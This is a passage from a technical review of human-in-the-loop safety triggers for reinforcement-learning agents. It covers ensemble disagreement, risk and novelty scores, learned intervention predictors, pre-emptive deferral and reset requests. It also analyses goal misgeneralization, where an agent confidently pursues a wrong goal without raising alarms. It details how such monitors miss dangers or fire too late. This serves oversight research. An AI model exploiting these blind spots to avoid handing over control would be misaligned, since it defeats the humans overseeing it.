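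The Oxford researchers trained five agents on CoinRun using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy directly and also learns to estimate the value of each state. They repeated this with different numbers of training levels. The agents again died in new levels, and this time combining the five did not significantly reduce deaths.

The OATML researchers attribute part of the difficulty to the delay between a mistake and its result. After a bad jump, the agent can take about five steps to land in the lava, and it cannot change course in the air. They suspect that averaging makes this worse because it breaks up coherent sequences of actions. For example, one agent might run towards the lava and leap over it, while another might stop at the edge. Either plan is safe on its own, but if the combined agent follows the first during the run-up and the second just before the jump,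 it may slide or fall into the lava. This could not happen in the grids, because the agent had no momentum and each step took effect at once. The researchers do not report testing this explanation.

A blocker that evaluates only the last action before a catastrophe would not help either, because in CoinRun the agent takes that action in midair, when blocking it changes nothing.

### Predicting a death a few steps ahead

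The ensemble's uncertainty was more useful for predicting deaths in CoinRun than averaging was for preventing them. The researchers gave each step a score

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where μ is the mean of the five agents' value estimates for the current state, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are adjustable weights. With a negative α and a positive β, for example, the score rises when the agents expect little reward or disagree about how much to expect. Setting β to 0 removes the disagreement, so comparing the two versions shows what it adds.

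The researchers collected one run on each of 1,000 new levels and tested whether the score could predict a death within the next step or the next ten. They did this for agents trained on 10 levels and on 200. They plotted the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of dangerous steps the score catches at each false-alarm rate. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous step scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a score that separates the two perfectly.

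Deaths one step away were much easier to predict than deaths up to ten steps away. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, including the standard deviation gave better predictions than the mean alone. It helped less with the ten-step window and with 200 training levels. The smaller benefit with 200 levels may mean that a larger share of the remaining deaths came from mistakes all five agents made, but the experiment does not test this.

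Such a curve measures only prediction. The researchers imagined a human taking over after each alarm, so the test does not show how many deaths a human could have prevented. If a jump takes five steps to land, a warning one step before death comes about four steps too late. Even the ten-step window includes the five steps in the air, so a score that raised alarms only during those five steps would catch half of the dangerous steps without preventing any deaths. A better test for handover would count only the alarms that came before the agent jumped.

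Longer warnings may be possible in other tasks. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) used the uncertainty of driving networks to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead. The most promising measure was mutual information, which is high when plausible versions of the same network are each confident but give different answers. A car can brake in that time, but the CoinRun agent has no useful action left once it is in the air.

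### Whether disagreement rises in unfamiliar situations

An ensemble can work as a trigger in new levels only if its members disagree more there. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested a related measure on Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels. It used a single agent with a learned model of the game. The agent can estimate a state's value directly or after using the model to predict one or more steps ahead, and the spread of these estimates replaces the disagreement between networks. After 100 million training steps, the spread was low in the training levels and higher in new ones. The spread in new levels fell as the number of training levels grew.

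This supports the idea that disagreement reflects unfamiliarity, but a new level also contains many harmless states. The Procgen result compares averages over whole sets of levels, so it does not show that the spread rises just before a death. The result is also consistent with a trigger that fires throughout every new level, which would be useless to an overseer.

Direct tests of whether ensembles detect unfamiliar states have given mixed results. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that ensembles detected such states reliably while a method based on dropout did not. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also got the best results from ensembles. But in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), both ensembles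 and dropout scored poorly, even though the unfamiliar states consisted entirely of noise, which two other methods detected very well.

The ranking can even be backwards. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes a case where the ROC curve fell below the line for random guessing, and the researchers had to swap the labels to get a curve of the normal shape. Swapping works in an experiment where researchers already know which states are unfamiliar. A designer without labelled examples of the new situation would not know to reverse the score, and the trigger would mostly fire in the wrong places.

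One explanation for such differences is that disagreement works only fairly close to the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict the results of actions. When the actions came from a policy for the task, the correlation between ensemble disagreement and prediction error was 0.678. When the actions were random, and so led further from the training data, the correlation was 0.027 and the result was inconclusive. Disagreement became less informative when either the starting situation or the planned actions were less familiar. This is a problem for a trigger, because the overseer most needs a warning when the agent has moved far from anything in training.

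### Difficult levels and dangerous moments

A warning score can also look better than it is if it tracks the difficulty of each level. Suppose half the levels are easy and half are hard, and the score is always high in hard levels and low in easy ones. Since most deaths happen in the hard levels, the score will predict deaths better than chance when researchers pool all the steps, even though it can't show when in a level the agent will die. Kenton and colleagues pooled steps from 1,000 levels with one run on each, so some of the predictive power they measured could have come from differences in difficulty. This effect would be weaker for the one-step window if the ensemble's uncertainty changed sharply just before death.

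*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measured how much this matters for agents built on language models by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. On 63,657 runs of at least ten turns, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. Training a predictor to rank runs of the same task raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

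In a robot's world model, however, disagreement did carry information about individual moments. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared predictions within the same run and at the same number of steps ahead. Disagreement still tracked prediction error, and its correlation with the run's overall difficulty was only 0.027. This is good evidence that an ensemble can do more than recognise difficult runs. But the study measured errors in predicted movement, and a small error next to a person may do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

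### How early a warning comes

*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of uncertainty at different points in language-model agents' runs, across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. The best measure, the model's self-reported confidence, reached 0.85 only when the run was complete. Combining the five measures did not improve on it.

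If the scores of failed and successful runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the designer accepts a false alarm on 5% of successful runs, the miss rates can be roughly estimated. A trigger halfway through the run, with an AUROC of 0.60, would miss about 90% of the failures, and a trigger at the end, with an AUROC of 0.85, would miss about 57%. These failures are mostly unfinished or incorrect tasks, not catastrophes, and the measures differ from the disagreement among five game-playing agents. But in both cases the prediction is best when little time remains to act on it.

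Disagreement about actions can cause additional false alarms. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, some of its proposed actions will go left and others right, although both are safe. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that the variance of such actions is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. Its method instead computes an entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, from the generated actions, allowing for the fact that good actions usually fall into a few distinct groups. It adds a separate score for unfamiliar observations. Kenton and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring disagreement about value, since two equally good routes have the same value.

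An agent can also use its uncertainty before it acts. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a model in varied practice environments where failure did no harm. The model learned to predict the effects of actions and which states were catastrophic, and to estimate its uncertainty about both. In a new environment, the agent planned ahead to avoid actions that could lead to catastrophe. It failed less often and earned more reward than the comparison methods in car driving, pole balancing, simulated running and object manipulation. Like the simulated look-ahead of Xu and colleagues, this planning could let an agent in CoinRun reject a bad jump before leaving the ground, but only if its practice environments had included lava.

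## Requests for help based on value estimates, novelty and risk

The CoinRun study measured only how well an ensemble's uncertainty predicted a death, and nobody took over after an alarm. Other groups have since built agents that hand over control when such a score crosses a threshold. Some scores measure disagreement about Q-values or the spread of possible outcomes, and others measure how unfamiliar a state is or how likely the agent is to fail. Most of these designs aim to save human effort or speed up learning, so their experiments report task success and the amount of help used, but rarely how often the trigger failed to fire at a dangerous step.

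### Disagreement among the heads of one network

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that asks a demonstrator for an action when its epistemic uncertainty is high and otherwise follows its own policy. The method is meant to make good use of a demonstrator who can give only limited advice. The demonstrator can be a person or a program, as long as it does much better than random play.

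Training several complete networks is expensive, so Da Silva and colleagues gave a single network several output layers, called heads. The heads share all the earlier layers, but each one produces its own Q-value for every action. They start from different random weights and can train on different samples of the agent's experience. The uncertainty in state *s* is the variance of the Q-values across the *h* heads, averaged over the set of actions *A*:

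$$\mu(s)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_h(s,a)\big)$$

As the agent learns, the heads' estimates converge, so the requests gradually stop. The experiments used five heads and fixed the threshold in advance, at 0.11 for a gridworld and 0.1 for Pong.

In the gridworld, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole, and either event ended the episode. On squares next to a hole, it had a 25% chance of falling in, whatever it did. The demonstrator was a program that followed the best possible policy and could supply up to 700 steps of advice. Once the agent asked for help, the demonstrator stayed in control until the episode ended.

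Da Silva and colleagues compared this uncertainty trigger with learning alone, with advice at random times and with "importance advising", in which the demonstrator watches every step and helps when its own Q-values for the best and worst actions are far apart. Across 200 repetitions, the uncertainty trigger earned more reward than learning alone or random advice and about as much as importance advising. It also used less advice than the other two advice methods, which both used the whole budget. In Pong, where the demonstrator was a trained agent, the uncertainty trigger beat all three alternatives. The Pong evidence is weaker because it comes from only 20 repetitions and the plots show 60% confidence intervals.

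Importance advising measures how much the choice of action matters, which the variance across heads does not capture. The heads can disagree about two harmless routes, or agree when the agent is at the edge of a hole. A trigger meant to prevent catastrophes would benefit from using both the agent's uncertainty and the stakes, but importance advising computes the stakes from the Q-values of a demonstrator, which must already have good estimates and watch the agent all the time.

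Averaging the variance over actions can also hide serious disagreement about one action. Suppose the five heads give "up" the values 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5, so three predict success and two predict a fall. The variance for this action is about 0.25. If the other three actions each have a variance of 0.01, the average is 0.07 and the agent doesn't ask for help. It may then choose "up", because the mean value of 0.16 could be the highest of the four.

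Heads on a shared network may also be less independent than the separately trained networks of an ensemble. If the shared layers produce the same output for lava and for ordinary ground, every head will also give the same output for both. Nuttall (2022) notes in a master's thesis that methods commonly use ensemble variance to decide when to ask for help, although researchers have done little to compare it with alternatives.

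Falling into a hole is a form of catastrophe, but Da Silva and colleagues report only reward and the amount of advice used. Reward drops both when the agent falls and when it takes a long route, so it doesn't measure how many falls the requests prevented. The demonstrators were programs, so the study did not measure human effort directly either.

### The spread of possible outcomes

An agent may be unable to predict the outcome even in a familiar situation. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) built an agent that asks for help when it estimates a high variance in its return, the total discounted reward from the current step onwards. It learns to estimate this variance without consulting an expert during training.

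To derive the estimate, split the return at step *t* into the immediate reward and the discounted return from the next step, then square both sides:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma R_{t+1}$$

$$R_t^2=r_t^2+2\gamma r_tR_{t+1}+\gamma^2R_{t+1}^2$$

The Q-value is the average return. Let *M* be the average squared return, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action that the agent will take there. If the state and action determine the immediate reward *r*, averaging over possible futures gives

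$$M(s,a)=r^2+2\gamma r\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[M(s',a')]$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=M(s,a)-Q(s,a)^2$$

The equation is recursive because *M* in one state depends on *M* in the next. After each step, the learning algorithm moves its estimate of *M* towards the right-hand side, just as it updates Q-values. During deployment, the agent asks for help whenever the variance reaches a threshold ε.

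Suppose that γ is 1 and a robot stands beside a trap. It has a 90% chance of reaching the goal, worth 1, and a 10% chance of falling into the trap, worth −1. Its average return is 0.8 and its average squared return is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. One step earlier, a move that costs 0.1 always takes the robot to this spot. There *Q* is 0.7 and *M* is 0.01 − 0.16 + 1 = 0.85, so the variance is again 0.36. The recursion has carried the warning back to a point where the robot could still avoid the trap. (The printed equation in the paper omits the factor *r* from the middle term. Applied literally, it would give a variance of 2.12 here.)

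Substituting the recursion into the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\operatorname{Var}_{s'}[Q(s',a')]+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\operatorname{Var}(s',a')]\Big)$$

The first term inside the brackets is the effect of chance on the next state, and the second is the effect of chance on everything after it. If the agent has learned *Q* and *M* perfectly, all of the variance is aleatoric. There is no separate term for the agent's ignorance, which affects the estimated variance only through errors in *Q* and *M*. These errors can raise or lower the estimate.

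The agent can therefore fail to request help in two kinds of dangerous situations. A robot that has never encountered a type of trap may estimate *Q* at 0.8 and *M* at 0.64, which gives a variance of 0. A robot that is certain to fall under its own policy has a *Q* of −1 and an *M* of 1, which also gives a variance of 0. Singi and colleagues argue that help is less useful when the outcome is certain, but the fall is certain only if the robot stays in control, and an expert might prevent it.

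The experiments tested the method on small maps with a program as the expert. On two of the maps the floor was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction with a probability of 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. The expert's moves never slipped, so its help protected the agent from chance, which a human overseer usually can't control.

On a third map, the agent saw only the five-by-five area around it, and some places looked identical. More training would not remove this ambiguity, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for the agent. The expert could see the whole map and therefore knew the agent's position. Handover can thus help with aleatoric uncertainty too, if the overseer has information that the agent lacks.

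The method found most of the truly uncertain states on two maps but fewer on the third. Singi and colleagues ran many simulations to find the five states with the highest variance on each map. The agent's own top five included four of them on a map with traps and four on the partly visible map, but only one on a map with a risky shortcut. When they compared the top ten instead, the two lists shared eight states on the map with traps, seven on the partly visible map and six on the map with the shortcut.

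A comparison agent treated calling the expert as one more action, with a penalty for each call. It needed about 70,000 expert calls during training on the slippery maps. Both agents did about equally well on the map with traps. On the map with the shortcut, the comparison agent got a higher return because it learned to enter the dangerous passage and call for help there, while the agent that had trained alone went around. The detour lowers the return, but it may be safer if the overseer might answer late.

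Singi and colleagues report average return against the number of expert calls, but not how often the agents fell into traps. Each agent also trained and ran on the same map, so the study did not test unfamiliar dangers.

### Novel states and risky states

In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues combine two triggers so a robot can ask for help both in unfamiliar states and in familiar ones that leave little room for error. The robot learns by imitation, copying a human supervisor's actions instead of learning from rewards.

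The novelty score measures disagreement within an ensemble of policies. Each policy proposes a movement described by several numbers, such as directions and rotations, and the score is the average variance of these numbers across the ensemble.

To measure risk, another network estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. If this estimate is *Q*<sub>G</sub>, then

$$\operatorname{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q_G(s,a)$$

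The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. A novel state triggers a request regardless of its estimated risk, because the risk estimate is reliable only near the training data. But if the ensemble happens to agree in an unfamiliar state, the decision depends on the risk estimate, which has no data to support it there.

Discounting also makes the risk estimate depend on distance from the goal. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 60 steps has a *Q*<sub>G</sub> of about 0.55 and a risk of 0.45, while a robot ten steps from the goal with a 30% chance of failure has a risk of about 0.37. Failure here means not reaching the goal, so a robot that reliably completes its task but spills hot tea on someone can still have a low risk score.

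The novelty and risk thresholds both follow from α, the share of steps at which the user wants the robot to ask for help. If α is 0.01, the software sets the thresholds so that only the top 1% of past novelty scores and the top 1% of past risk scores would have triggered a request. The human gives control back when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median of past states. This rule is stricter than the one for asking, to keep control from switching back and forth.

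In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All methods started from 30 human demonstrations. The table gives success rates after training, and the number of human actions per successful training episode.

| Who or what starts the handover | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
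| Risk only | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| The human | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Predicted difference from the human's action (LazyDAgger) | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |

The combination did best, but the robot also received more than twice as many human actions as when the human chose when to step in. This extra teaching may explain some of its higher success rate without help. The column for success with help is more informative about the triggers. With the risk trigger alone, the robot failed in 8 of 20 trials even though a human was available. In at least some of these, the trigger probably failed to request help when it was needed, though the human may also have handed control back too early. The full method succeeded in all 20 trials, which is encouraging, but a method with a true failure rate as high as 14% would still have a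 5% chance of doing so.

In a physical test, a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. Without human help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, and in 10 of 15 after training in which the human chose when to intervene. With help, it succeeded every time after either kind of training.

Hoque and colleagues also asked 10 people to play a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger. The participants found 33.0 pairs of cards instead of 20.9 and had to step in less often. This is good evidence that the method reduces the demand on human attention. The measures all concern task success and human effort, not catastrophes.

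### A trigger learned from an expert's corrections

Cai and colleagues drop the ensemble and train a network to predict whether an expert would intervene. Their adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) starts with one or two runs in which the expert watches and makes corrections. In each corrected state, the expert's action *a*<sub>h</sub> gets the label −1, meaning that no intervention is necessary. The agent's own action *a*<sub>r</sub> gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set limit. The network *Q*<sup>I</sup> learns these labels by minimising

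$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q^I(s,a_h)+1\big)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[f(a_r,a_h)\big(Q^I(s,a_r)-1\big)^2\right]$$

where *f* is 1 if the two actions differ by more than the limit and 0 otherwise. A further term passes these values back to earlier states, as in ordinary Q-learning, so that the agent can ask before it makes the mistake. Without this term, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

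The members of an ensemble may all choose the same wrong action in a state that they have seen many times. AIM's score stays high in such a state as long as the agent's action differs from the expert's, and falls once the agent has learned what to do. In a small road scene, AIM requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also requested it along stretches of road that the agent had often driven.

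Cai and colleagues compared the two methods in the driving simulator and in a grid of rooms connected by doors. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of expert help during training.

| | ThriftyDAgger | AIM | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: success rate | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Driving: share of training steps under expert control | 21% | 24% | – |
| Rooms: success rate | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
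| Rooms: share of training steps under expert control | 27% | 9% | – |

In the rooms, AIM needed much less help. In the driving task, it used a slightly larger share of expert steps than ThriftyDAgger, so its advantage there probably comes from asking at more useful moments. The reported success rates come from the best version of each agent saved during training, so they may all be somewhat too high.

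The study came closer than the earlier ones to measuring danger. Cai and colleagues counted a state as safety-critical if the expert braked suddenly or turned sharply, and recorded how often the agent's action differed from the expert's in those states. AIM's agents differed less often than ThriftyDAgger's throughout training and had a lower safety cost when they drove alone on test roads. These results describe the agents' driving but don't give the share of dangerous steps at which the trigger did not request help, because an agent that has learned to brake correctly no longer needs to ask.

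The "experts" were trained neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show how well AIM would work with slow or mistaken human corrections. The labels also exist only for states where the expert took control, so the network, like the blocker in the Atari study, has to generalise from them to dangers that the expert never corrected.

### What a budget does and doesn't control

AIM sets its threshold much as ThriftyDAgger does, at the score that the top 5% of past steps exceeded. This makes the amount of help easier to predict but does not control the miss rate. If an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 8% are dangerous, and may ask for help on 5%, it has 500 requests for 800 dangerous steps and must miss at least 300 of them. The total it misses depends on how well the score separates dangerous steps from safe ones.

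| How the score ranks the steps | Query rate | Dangerous steps with a request | Dangerous steps missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dangerous steps above all safe ones | 5% | 500 | 300 | 37.5% |
| At random | 5% | 40 | 760 | 95% |
| All dangerous steps below all safe ones | 5% | 0 | 800 | 100% |

An overseer would get 500 requests whichever trigger was running, so they could not tell the triggers apart by workload. If only 0.5% of steps were dangerous, an agent whose score identified danger perfectly could ask for help on all 50 of them, but it would still make 450 unnecessary requests to fill its quota.

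The threshold also changes with the agent's experience. When a robot enters a more dangerous building, more of its scores will exceed the threshold at first. As these high scores are added to the record of past states, the threshold rises until the robot again asks for help at the chosen rate. A situation that would have triggered a request in the first week may not trigger one in the second, even if it is just as dangerous.

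Hoque and colleagues suggest that a user could choose a lower rate of requests at night, when fewer operators are available. This would keep the queue short, but the robot would also ask for help with fewer of the dangers it met.

The budget doesn't directly limit human time either. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger requested help because of novelty on 1.15% of steps and because of risk on 0.79%. Each trigger had its own 1% allowance, so the total was close to 2%. But each request could lead to a long takeover, and in successful training episodes the human performed an average of 43.6 of about 104 actions, or 42%. Hoque and colleagues argue that limiting requests limits the burden on the human when switching attention takes longer than the help itself, as it may for someone who has to walk over to a robot. An operator already at the controls would notice the time spent acting more than the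 number of requests.

### Deferring before the harm is visible

A trigger can recognise danger correctly and still ask too late. In medicine, a poor treatment may do its damage hours before any measurement gets worse. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare the long-term results of deferring now with those of carrying on. Their rule defers to the expert in state *s* when

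$$P\big(V_{\text{agent}}(s)<V_{\text{defer}}(s)-c\big)>\tau$$

Here *V*<sub>agent</sub> is the expected total reward if the agent continues, including any benefit from deferring later. *V*<sub>defer</sub> is the expected total reward if the expert takes over now, and *c* is the cost of the expert's time. The software calculates the probability by sampling many models of how patients respond to treatment, each consistent with the data, and counting how often deferral gives the better result. It defers if this share exceeds τ. The models allow a patient's response to change over time.

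In a toy problem, a simulated patient moves through eight states. State 6 gives a reward of −5 and every other state gives 1. For part of the episode, the agent's policy takes bad actions in states 2, 3 and 4. These actions do not reduce the immediate reward, but they make state 6 more likely later. A rule that looks only one step ahead defers in state 6, after the harm has happened, while the pre-emptive rule defers in the earlier states.

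Joshi and colleagues also used simulators of sepsis and type 1 diabetes. The table gives the average total reward.

| Rule | Toy problem | Sepsis | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never defers | 4.88 | −0.83 | 25.8 |
| Defers on the basis of the next reward | 4.87 | −0.39 | 64.9 |
| Defers pre-emptively | 5.85 | −0.34 | 65.2 |

Looking ahead helped most in the toy problem. In the diabetes simulator, its advantage over the one-step rule was within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues explain that the agent's bad actions in the medical simulators also reduced the immediate reward, so the one-step rule could detect them in time. They had programmed these periods of bad treatment themselves, and the expert was also a program. The experiment shows that the rule can find a known weakness in a policy, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that the sampled models leave out.

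They also divided the uncertainty at the moment of deferral into aleatoric (chance) and epistemic (ignorance) parts. In one example from each simulator, the epistemic part was about 1% of the total variance in the toy problem, 9% in sepsis and 1% in diabetes. Deferral was still useful because the expert's policy produced better results. A trigger that fires only when epistemic uncertainty is high might not have fired in these cases.

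The rule is less suited to catastrophes that seem unlikely. Suppose 3 of 100 sampled models predict that the next dose will kill the patient, while in the other 97 continuing is slightly better than deferring. The probability that deferral is better is then 3%. If τ is 10%, the agent gives the dose. A larger penalty for death would not change this, because the rule counts the models in which deferral is better, regardless of how much better. A very low τ would prevent this but cause many more deferrals. The study measured reward and uncertainty in simulation, and did not count deaths or other catastrophes separately.

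### Asking for help once stuck

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that asks for help after something has gone wrong. A robot arm practising alone may push a mug out of its own reach and then spend hours unable to learn anything. Usually a person has to keep checking for this. With the paper's method, PAINT, the agent learns to recognise such states itself and calls a person to put the mug back.

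Xie and colleagues call a state irreversible if the agent can't get back to its normal starting conditions without help. A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the agent asks a person for a reset when this falls below 0.5. At the reset, the person also labels a recording of the agent's recent experience. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only needs to label enough states to locate the change. The software picks the middle state of the recording for the person to label, then the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A recording of 100,000 steps needs only about 17 labels.

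The agent also learns to avoid these states, because its training replaces the reward there with one slightly worse than any the task can give. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much the classifier's errors can reduce the quality of the resulting policy. If its estimate is never wrong by more than δ in any state, the loss in Q-value is at most

$$\frac{2\delta(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

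where the two values of *R* are the highest and lowest possible rewards and ε is the extra penalty. In practice this guarantee is weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is negligible, an error of only 0.01 allows a loss of 200, but no policy can collect more than 100. The limit on δ must also hold in every state, including those that the agent has never visited, and a network trained on visited states gives no such assurance.

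The method saved a lot of labour. In two simulated tasks, one with a mug on a table and one with a peg, the agents needed 80 and 124 resets respectively, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. In a maze with trenches, a person would have had to answer about 3,260 questions to label 200,000 states. The maze classifier raised many potential false alarms because it marked almost everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible. This did little harm, since the agent did not need to go there to reach the goal.

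The method suits these tasks because a person can undo the failure. If the robot drops a mug, someone can put it back on the table, and the robot continues with a useful new example. A catastrophe is irreversible in a stronger sense, because resetting the robot does not repair the damage. If the robot asks for help only after it has injured someone, the request may bring help sooner but can't prevent the injury.

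Training makes the mismatch worse because the classifier, like Lipton and colleagues' fear model, learns only from failures that have already happened. In the maze, Xie and colleagues let the agent keep moving at random after it detected that it was stuck, to collect a wider variety of failures. The agent learned less efficiently without this step.

Xie and colleagues also warn that the classifier may mark irreversible states as reversible if they first appear late in training, delaying the next request for a long time. In the mug example, this mistake wastes practice time until someone notices. The study reports task success, resets and labels. The number of resets partly reflects how often the agents got stuck, but it also includes false alarms. None of the failures in the simulated tasks was a catastrophe.

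## Agents that pursue the wrong goal without registering uncertainty

Most triggers in these experiments fire when the agent is unsure of its next action, expects to fail or reaches an unfamiliar state. An agent that learned the wrong goal may set off none of these triggers, because it can pursue that goal confidently and skillfully. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether and when such an agent asks for help.

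### A coin that was always in the same place

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a substitute goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, the platform game in which Kenton and colleagues studied deaths in new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall. Running to the wall therefore earned the same reward as running to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, agents often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

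An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it fairly often, because the coin may be on its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The success rate alone is therefore weak evidence of which goal an agent has learned.

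More varied training helps. In the 2021 study, agents missed the coin less often when it appeared in a random place in more of their training levels. But the designer has to know in advance that the coin's position matters, just as Saunders and colleagues had to know which barriers in Space Invaders were missing from their data.

The problem extends beyond objects that are easy to overlook. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit several locations in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers introduced a partner that visited the locations in the worst order, the agent kept following, even though its observations included its past reward and so contained evidence that following was now a mistake.

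### The mentor and the triggers

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent with PPO on the original levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with moved coins. Whenever the trigger fired, the mentor's action replaced the first agent's for one step. The first agent did not learn from this help. The researchers ran each trigger on 1,000 generated levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin at each query rate.

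Five of the triggers used the agent's output. The policy network produces a number for each action, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. The agent asked for help if the highest probability was low, if the highest logit was low, or if the probability or logit of the action it had actually picked was low. The fifth trigger used the entropy of the probabilities

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

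which is high when the agent spreads its choice over many actions. With four actions, an agent that picks "right" with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17, while an agent that picks all four equally often has an entropy of 1.39. If the first agent is running past the coin, its entropy gives no warning.

Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, a method for detecting anomalies. It trains a separate network *f* to place observations from the training levels as close as possible to a central point *c*. The anomaly score of a new observation *x* is its distance from that point:

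$$D(x)=\lVert f(x)-c\rVert$$

In one version, *x* was the raw game image, and in the other it was the agent's internal features (the output of the second-to-last layer of its policy network). The last trigger made the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from scores recorded in the training levels. When they chose a threshold that 5% of training steps would cross, each of the five output triggers also produced requests on about 5% of steps after the coin had moved. Other percentages matched just as closely. On average, then, the agent was about as sure of its actions in levels where its goal was wrong as in levels where it was right.

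### Requests that come after the mistake

The output triggers fired mostly at the right-hand wall, where the agent had always found the coin in training, and rarely when the agent came to the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became uncertain only when it reached the wall and the level did not end as usual.

| Trigger | Success at equal query rates | When it fired |
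|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, logits or entropy | Better than no help, but clearly worse than random asking | Mostly at the right-hand wall |
| Deep SVDD on the raw image | Slightly better than the output triggers | Not reported |
| Deep SVDD on internal features | About the same as random asking | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin |
| Random asking | Clearly better than the output triggers | Throughout the level |

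All the triggers improved on the agent's unaided performance, even at low query rates. In announcing the paper, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2024) summarised the answer as "mostly yes" but added that the methods have substantial weaknesses. The improvement proves little about whether a trigger detects anything, because a mentor that knows where the coin is will raise the success rate whenever it acts, even if it is called at random.

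Random asking did well because it brought in the mentor early. If the agent asks with probability *p* at each step, the chance of at least one request in *k* steps is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the coin is on the screen for 20 steps before the agent passes it. At a query rate of 10%, the random trigger has an 88% chance of firing at least once in that time, while a trigger with the same query rate that fires only at the wall will miss the coin entirely. But if the mentor could prevent the mistake at only one step, the random trigger would fire at that step 10% of the time. Random querying is therefore a useful comparison for mistakes that develop over many steps, but it protects poorly against a sudden fall.

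A late request for help can still be useful in CoinRun, because the mentor can walk back to the coin. But the mentor helped for only one step at a time, so the agent may have regained its confidence and turned right again as soon as it left the wall. If the mistake is catastrophic, the mentor cannot undo it after a late request.

### Whether the network represents the coin

Trinh and colleagues explain the late requests by what the network learned to ignore. In training, the wall already showed the agent where to go, so the network could earn full reward without registering the coin. Call the internal features φ(*s*), and suppose that two states, one with a coin in the middle of the level and one without, produce the same features. Then for any trigger *g* that uses only those features,

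$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(\phi(s_1))=g(\phi(s_2))$$

No threshold can separate the two states. This is also true for the action probabilities, because the network computes them from the features. Combining several such scores would not help.

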